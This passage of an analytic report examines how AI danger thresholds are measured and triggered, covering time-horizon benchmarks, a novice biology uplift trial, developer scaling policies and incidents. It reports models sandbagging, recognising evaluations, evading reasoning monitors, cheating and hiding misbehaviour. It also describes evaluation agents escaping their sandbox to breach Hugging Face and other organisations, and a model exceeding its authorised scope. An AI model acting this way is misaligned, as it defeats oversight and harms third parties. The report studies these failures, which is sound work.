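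The choice of statistical method explains little of this revision. In ErnestScribbler's variations on METR's analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that inflates all horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. The growth estimate would be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which he could not test. Those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the error would increase as models improve.

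The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizons of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, mostly within the range where difficulty is nearly flat. On Fithian's scale, progress since o1 has therefore been faster, relative to that earlier gain, than the raw horizons suggest.

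In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue the opposite. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but if he is right, a trigger based on benchmark horizons will fire increasingly early relative to real capability.

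Some triggers are based on the speed of progress. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated in November 2026, based on 11 weeks inside the company, that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the trigger's threshold of 2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has a 35% to 55% chance of being above 2.

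Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic judged in August that its models had not reached the line. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the later report, that they have already crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included newer internal models in its analysis. Under the cut-off of 1/(1 + *R*), the trigger should fire here if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, and most people who worry about this danger think a miss is far worse than that.

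### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The closest thing to a direct test for biological weapons is a randomised trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

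Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a success ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled all five in a later, unplanned analysis. They estimated that the AI group's success on a typical task was 1.42 times the other group's (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance of at least some improvement.

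The main comparison has a *P* value of 0.759, so a trigger based on the usual 5% significance test would not fire. But the trial was much weaker than planned because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and they correspond to separations of about 1.3 and 2.3. The design had aimed for a separation of 2.9 for an effect about as large as a tripling.

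A loss-based rule depends on the probability that the models are dangerous, so the regulator must first decide how much help counts as dangerous. If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in seven chance that AI at least doubles a novice's success rate and about a 1% chance that it at least triples it.

| Help that counts as dangerous | Probability | Fires at a loss ratio of 5 (cut-off 17%) | Fires at a loss ratio of 50 (cut-off 2%) |
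|---|---|---|---|
| At least doubles success | about 14% | No | Yes |
| At least triples success | about 1% | No | No |

The main comparison gives a similar answer when combined with a base rate. Four successes with AI against five without are about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as they are if AI has no effect. A regulator who thought a doubling 10% likely before the trial should now think it about 4.5% likely, which is still above the 2% cut-off. The trial is too weak a test to show that AI has no effect.

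The same trial also shows how arbitrary the 5% significance threshold is. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (*P* = 0.059). Counting only participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions gives a *P* value of 0.025. The choice of how to treat dropouts therefore determines whether the result is significant, though it barely changes the evidence.

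The trial's participants received a working laboratory and supplies, and the cloning task was easier than real cloning, so their success rates probably overstate what novices could achieve alone. But the trial may understate what novices could do with later, stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results to estimate the worst case at the frontier. They also found a gap between the trial's results and written biology tests, on which the same kind of model outperforms experts. A trigger based only on those tests would have fired on models that gave novices modest help at most.

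### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers can also miss a model's abilities because they prompt or equip it poorly, which is called *under-elicitation*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes common remedies in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Testers can use versions of the model trained to refuse less, match the effort a determined attacker would make, and allow for techniques not yet invented. The Forum notes that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later through better prompts or tools, so a test result may need an expiry date.

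Under-elicitation biases scores downwards, which is the more harmful direction in the running example. The size of the bias is hard to measure because it depends on techniques the testers didn't try. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, which looks like under-use. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so the data don't show that more use would have raised success.

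A model may also do worse on purpose, which testers call *sandbagging*. To do this, it must recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that models often reasoned about being evaluated, and that this awareness made them less likely to take covert actions they were not supposed to take. The experiments did not measure whether models hid skills, but they mean that a good result on an honesty test partly reflects the model's awareness of being tested.

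Awareness appears to be growing. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Its scores on high-level biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging there, but he gives no evidence of it, and ordinary noise could produce the same drop.

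Sandbagging does more damage than ordinary bias because the models that did it would tend to be the dangerous ones. Suppose one dangerous model in five detects that it is being tested and scores like a harmless model. At the usual threshold of 0.14, the hit rate falls from 97% to 86% and the expected loss rises from 0.56 to 1.08 units, which is worse than firing the trigger for every model.

The regulator can't fix this by moving the threshold either. A fifth of the dangerous models imitate harmless ones, so every score, however low, is at least 0.2 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. The trigger should fire whenever this likelihood ratio is above 0.18, so it should fire at every score, which makes the test useless. In general, this happens once the share of dangerous models that hide this way exceeds the odds against danger divided by the loss ratio. At a base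 rate of 1%, that limit is above 100%, so the test remains useful however many dangerous models hide.

### What several indicators add

Averaging several tests raises the separation, but by less when their errors are related. If each of *n* tests has a separation of *d*′ and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of all the scores has a separation of

*d*′ × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

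When the errors are related, the separation cannot exceed *d*′/√ρ, however many tests the regulator adds. The table starts from tests that each have a separation of 1 and, used alone, give a loss of 0.87 in the running example.

| Correlation between errors | Separation with 4 tests | Separation with 10 tests | Most that any number can reach | Loss per model with 4 tests | Loss per model with 10 tests |
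|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.16 | no limit | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

If the correlation between tests is 0.5, going from four tests to ten saves only 0.03 units per model. Making the tests less alike helps much more than adding tests of the same kind.

The errors in many AI evaluations are probably strongly correlated, though nobody seems to have measured how strongly. If one team uses the same prompts and tools in every test, weak prompts lower every score. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Automatically scored tests also favour similar tasks, so agreement between METR's time horizons and a general benchmark index is weaker confirmation than it seems. A trial with novices, or a record of what agents complete inside a company, has different sources of error, so it adds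 more evidence.

METR combined several kinds of evidence when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it had no usable time horizon for the model, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. The benchmark scores are a second indicator, though they came from the developer. The trend is closer to a base rate, since it predicts what any new model can probably do and contains no information about this one. A trigger has to catch a model that leaps ahead of the trend, but using the trend as evidence makes such a leap seem less likely.

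### No dangerous models to test against

All the separations above compare levels of an indicator, such as a horizon of 20 hours with one of 10. They would equal the separation between dangerous and harmless models only if danger began exactly at the higher level. Without models known to be dangerous, testers cannot measure the hit rate the way radiologists can, by checking a mammogram reading against a later biopsy.

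Developers instead use human performance for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold, so if a novice using a model still falls well short of an expert, that counts as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The biology trial could test such an assumption for individual laboratory skills, but no ethical experiment could test it for a weapon. Developers could also check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to without needing any dangerous models, but according to the Forum they often do too little of this.

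Detected minor misconduct gives some evidence of how often dangerous models would be caught. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told it of cases in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this mildly reassuring, since a company that catches small offences would probably also catch systematic attempts to gain power. The inference is reasonable, but it rests only on offences that somebody noticed. METR adds that it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says that ruling this out would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

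## What happened when AI developers' triggers fired

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least seven times that a model, or the pace of AI progress, had or might have reached one of their danger thresholds. They usually acted before they had proof, and their policies give them a lot of discretion over when to act.

### Where the thresholds are now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. The first covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second, which is higher, covers AI that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as harmful as Covid-19. The third covers AI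 that could sabotage the organisations relying on it. The fourth covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

These thresholds describe the dangerous capability itself, with no fixed margin below it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level in effective computing power (raw computing power multiplied by efficiency gains). If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in an example from the current policy, a sixfold buffer gives almost ten months of warning. If that growth took only six months, the buffer would give less than five.

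Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because nobody could yet predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. The size of the margin has been a matter of judgement since then. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its log of revisions that its tests in one area were never designed to establish the buffer.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical, the higher of the two levels, also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,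 reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit early alarm. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "critical capability levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Each level has a lower alert threshold, which should fire if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind can move the alert threshold or test more often if faster progress makes the margin too small. Version 3.1 also adds lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, with proportionately lighter safeguards.

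That alert threshold allows for the time between tests but not the time needed to build safeguards. Google DeepMind also says it may wait until a model reaches a level to choose specific safeguards. The alert therefore comes early enough only if suitable safeguards are already available or quick to add.

After an alert, experts assess how close the model is to the critical level. If they find that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if harmless models have started to set off the alert, but the company would be moving the threshold right after seeing a result it might prefer not to act on. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders.

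### The firings

| Date | Developer and model | Danger | Evidence | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Helping novices make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | Stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 | In force at release, seven months after Anthropic outlined them |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Helping novices make chemical or biological weapons | No definitive evidence | Treated as High | In force at release, a month after OpenAI outlined its preparations |
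| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | No definitive evidence | Treated as High | In force at release |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Hacking at the Critical level | Strong early test results and expert judgement | Paused internal work that did not meet tighter controls | Announced a day after OpenAI reached its conclusion |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Hacking at the Critical level | Working attacks on well-protected software | Limited access, stronger refusals, live monitoring | 25 days after the August statement, two days before release |
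| October 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra | Hacking at the Critical level | OpenAI's own rating | The protections built for Astra | Already built |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Forecasts and the overall rate of progress | Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" | No date given |

Anthropic and OpenAI announced the first three trigger firings when they released the models, so the dates show when the safeguards took effect but don't show how long the safeguards took to build. By October 2024, Anthropic was already working on the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection for model weights. The safeguards were ready for Opus 4 because Anthropic had started long before it knew which model would need them.

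A safeguard that is switched on may still not work. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters. Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk as a result, though not above "low". For requests that fell into the gap, the trigger had fired but the safeguard was missing, which has the same effect as the trigger failing to fire.

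Astra is the best-documented case. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter security, monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and a pause for internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

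By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks based on known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. These are OpenAI's own results, but it is reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check them.

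OpenAI announced Astra's release in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September. It had spent the weeks since the August statement building and testing protections, and it announced the Critical rating once it judged them sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring.

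OpenAI expected the safeguards to also interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks that had little to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. By late October, OpenAI had released Terra, also rated Critical, to paying users at half the price of its predecessor. The rating held back the next model far less after OpenAI had built safeguards for an earlier one.

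### A firing based on a forecast

Anthropic disclosed the latest firing in the prospectus for its public share offering. In the original filing of 26 October 2026, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet its threshold for AI research. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article partly credited to a bot, compares the three versions.

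A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy's threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling of progress. Zinner points out that waiting for benchmark scores to show the doubling would make the decision late, since the research that produced those scores would already be finished.

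The trigger may still have fired almost four months late, if Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold in July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Zinner. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

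Outsiders cannot settle the question. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. It also withheld the forecasts for future models, and its November decision rests on forecasts.

Anthropic had started part of its response, its most ambitious security research, by April, before the trigger fired. It also plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats. But its commitments to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing, and the filing contains no date for any new restriction.

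### What "cannot rule out" means as a threshold

A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" a danger fires the trigger unless the evidence puts the probability of danger below a low cut-off. None of the companies has published its cut-off, but any cut-off implies a loss ratio *R*, because the cut-off equals 1/(1 + *R*). The table uses the earlier example, with a separation of 2 and a base rate of one in ten.

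| The trigger fires if the probability of danger is above | Implied loss ratio | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 58% |
| 5% | 19 | 92% | 27% |
| 50% | 1 | 46% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% | under 0.1% |

A "cannot rule out" standard belongs somewhere in the first two rows of the table. A standard that requires proof belongs in the last row, where a developer treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. OpenAI used both standards for Astra. It tightened its controls because it could not rule out Critical ability, but gave the formal rating only after the model had carried out attacks. This resembles the two-stage trigger discussed earlier, with a less burdensome response at the lower threshold.

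Anthropic has applied different standards to different dangers. For weapons, it activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out the danger. For AI research, it decided in August that the threshold had not been met, although its own estimate was close. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before. The same evidence would probably have fired the trigger under the weapons standard. A developer that waits until a doubling is more likely than not is acting as if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

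The lenient standard also has a weakness in that it relies on tests that can clear a harmless model, and those tests become less able to do so as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so needed more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests. If every new model gets full marks, a developer can't rule out danger for any of them, and the trigger fires every time.

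Anthropic partly accepted this. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This amounts to a trigger that always fires for such models, but writing a report is much less burdensome than delaying a model.

### Why nobody finds out whether a precautionary rating was right

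If no disaster follows a precautionary rating, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. The bank buffers in the back-tests have the same problem.

Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would have a 10% chance each year of leading to an attack that investigators could trace to it, and safeguards cut this to 1%. With safeguards, a year without such an attack is 99% likely if the model is dangerous and 100% likely if it is harmless. Someone who thought the model 50% likely to be dangerous would think it 49.7% likely after a year without an attack. At that rate, no realistic period of observation would show whether the model is dangerous.

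The closest thing to a later check on the 2025 weapons ratings is the laboratory trial with novices, which used leading models from about the same time. Its main comparison showed no benefit from AI, which suggests a false alarm, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Developers have little reason to pay for such a check, because it could show that they restricted a harmless product or that their models were dangerous.

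Astra is the exception. OpenAI confirmed its own warning within 25 days, because finding an unknown flaw in real software is direct evidence of hacking ability. Researchers can test hacking skill on real systems with the owners' permission, but they can't ethically test whether a model helps someone release a pathogen. Developers can therefore learn from experience where to set hacking triggers, while their weapons triggers could be wrong for years without anyone knowing.

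### The Hugging Face intrusion as a possible miss

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI's trigger for this kind of ability had already fired. The company had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February. Astra, the first model rated Critical, was not involved. The High level required safeguards before deployment, but the agents were working in an internal evaluation. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the threshold was low enough to catch these models, but the safeguards it required should also have covered internal evaluations.

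Another reading is that the Critical threshold, which requires safeguards during development, was too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had said the threshold sounded extremely high and warned that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. Breaking into a real company without being told to looks close to the second definition of Critical, although people could argue about how well protected the target was.

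The same critique described misuse through a company's own servers as relatively low-stakes, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could withdraw the model. A smaller incident did come first, and OpenAI tightened its controls in response. But the agents acted on their own inside the company, so withdrawing a product would not have stopped them.

Containment was slow. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

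OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that a trigger based on behaviour could have given ample warning. However, the replay was an easy test because OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for.

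On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Constantin estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power.

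Anthropic had a similar problem. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Incidents set off most of the long pauses of 2026. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion and held back a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards to both the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within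 its authorised scope in testing.

### Triggers that developers loosened

Companies have also changed their triggers. Some changes, such as Google DeepMind's tracked levels, made the policies stricter, but the changes below loosened them.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer | Tests could not predict the distance to a threshold |
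| October 2024 | At Anthropic, an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only further tests and faster preparation | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | It did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | The main threat was users getting round the filters, not theft |
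| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specified that its research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to detect accelerating self-improvement |

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before ASL-3 took effect. Its reasoning is plausible for the weapons threshold, because a leak through the public product would reach far more people than one dishonest employee could. But the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet it.

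OpenAI's removal of persuasion differed from the other changes because it eliminated the indicator altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Mowshowitz found the company's reasons unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but wrote that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. The old threshold had been very high, covering a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

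The most important change is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, in which case it has to match them. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

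Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

In the formula's terms, Anthropic is arguing that a pause by one company prevents only part of the harm. That justifies a higher threshold, as it does for a late response, but it does not by itself justify waiting for clear evidence of a lead. Even if the loss ratio fell from 50 to 10, the threshold for pausing would rise only to a 9% probability of danger. In a close race, clear evidence of a lead may never appear, so the pause might not happen however probable the danger is.

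In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts a list of Anthropic's failings by Nathan Calvin, a critic of its lobbying on AI law. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that its models were safe enough. He also complained that the separate framework it publishes for legal compliance contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot. These decisions show that the company sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but they do not replace a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

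The other two developers also take rivals into account. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Google DeepMind counts the risk from its own release as lower if similar models with few safeguards are already public. The least careful developer can therefore weaken the response at all three companies, which makes coordination important. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

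### A proposed limit for all developers

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* as a common indicator that could support such coordination. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's own perplexity values on a logarithmic scale.

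| Model or stage | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Major advances in hacking and mathematics | below 0.80 |
| A model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 |
| OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "significantly help", and developers could track it as it falls during training. On these figures, the gap between the 0.76 model and the next expected jump is smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a limit would have to be set soon to leave any margin.

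Pachocki acknowledges serious weaknesses in his proposal. Developers measure perplexity on different data, and it does not correspond directly to any particular task. Letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a trigger based on perplexity could miss a dangerous system. When he published the proposal, no other developer was reported to have agreed to it.

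## What people say and do about misses and false alarms

Nobody can measure the base rate or the loss ratio directly, but surveys, economic models and the safety rules of other industries show what people believe these numbers are. Experiments show how people behave when the best threshold is known.

### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

In the most quoted survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of the researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean of the 1,321 answers was three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, depending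 on the question.

Other groups gave very different answers.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction from AI within 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Almost the same as the first question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
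| Four groups of experts in an older survey | Human-level AI turns out to be an existential catastrophe | 6% to 24%, depending on the group |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | Catastrophe from AI | 0.38% |

The 14.4% comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The older survey comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), and its two theoretically minded groups gave figures about three times as high as its two technical groups did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports the last two rows.

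Part of the spread comes from who chose to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the Harvard figure largely to a self-selected audience, but also mentions a change in the question's wording and two more years of AI progress. Incentives also affect the answers. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus forecasters can safely predict survival, since their points won't matter if everybody dies.

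In the running example, with a separation of 2 and a loss ratio of 50, the best trigger depends heavily on whose estimate the regulator uses as the base rate. It would fire for 3% of harmless models with the superforecasters' estimate, 30% with the median researcher's and 83% with the Harvard audience's.

None of these groups estimated the narrower figure that a trigger needs, and Growiec and Prettner's breakdown shows how large the difference can be. In their scheme, catastrophe requires that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives and that it takes over the main decisions. Its goals must then either be wrong from the start or go wrong later with no way to correct them. One set of numbers that reproduces the superforecasters' 0.38% gives the first event a 20% chance and each of the others 10%:

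0.2 × 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0038

For someone who believes these numbers, the chance of catastrophe once AI has taken over the main decisions is the part in brackets, 19%. A trigger aimed at that moment should use 19% as its base rate, and it would then fire at 59% of harmless models instead of 3%. The four inputs are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for them. Such a survey would be more useful for setting triggers than another estimate of the overall risk.

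### What economic models imply about the loss ratio

A cut-off of *q* implies a loss ratio of (1 − *q*)/*q*. Economists can estimate the highest risk that a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI, and the same formula converts that risk into a loss ratio.

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With a takeover, it might grow by 30% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

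The answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in this model also describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so even explosive growth can add only a little to the welfare people already have, while extinction takes all of it away.

| Risk aversion | Highest chance of extinction the planner accepts | Implied loss ratio if an alarm means never building the AI | Implied loss ratio if an alarm means a one-year delay |
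|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.2 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 360 | 9,400 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 87,000 | 1.9 million |

Below a risk aversion of 1, in the case of 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, because most studies of individual behaviour find them. (Their text prints the tolerable risk at 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the calculations behind it give 0.28%.)

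They don't calculate the last column, which applies their model to a milder response, a one-year delay that is assumed to remove the danger completely. At a risk aversion of 1, never building the AI loses 45% of the value of the good future, while building it a year later loses about 1.3%. So a planner who would accept about a 45% risk of extinction rather than never build the AI would delay it for a year to avoid a risk of about 1.3%. Much of the disagreement about how cautious to be may come from some people picturing a delay and others a ban.

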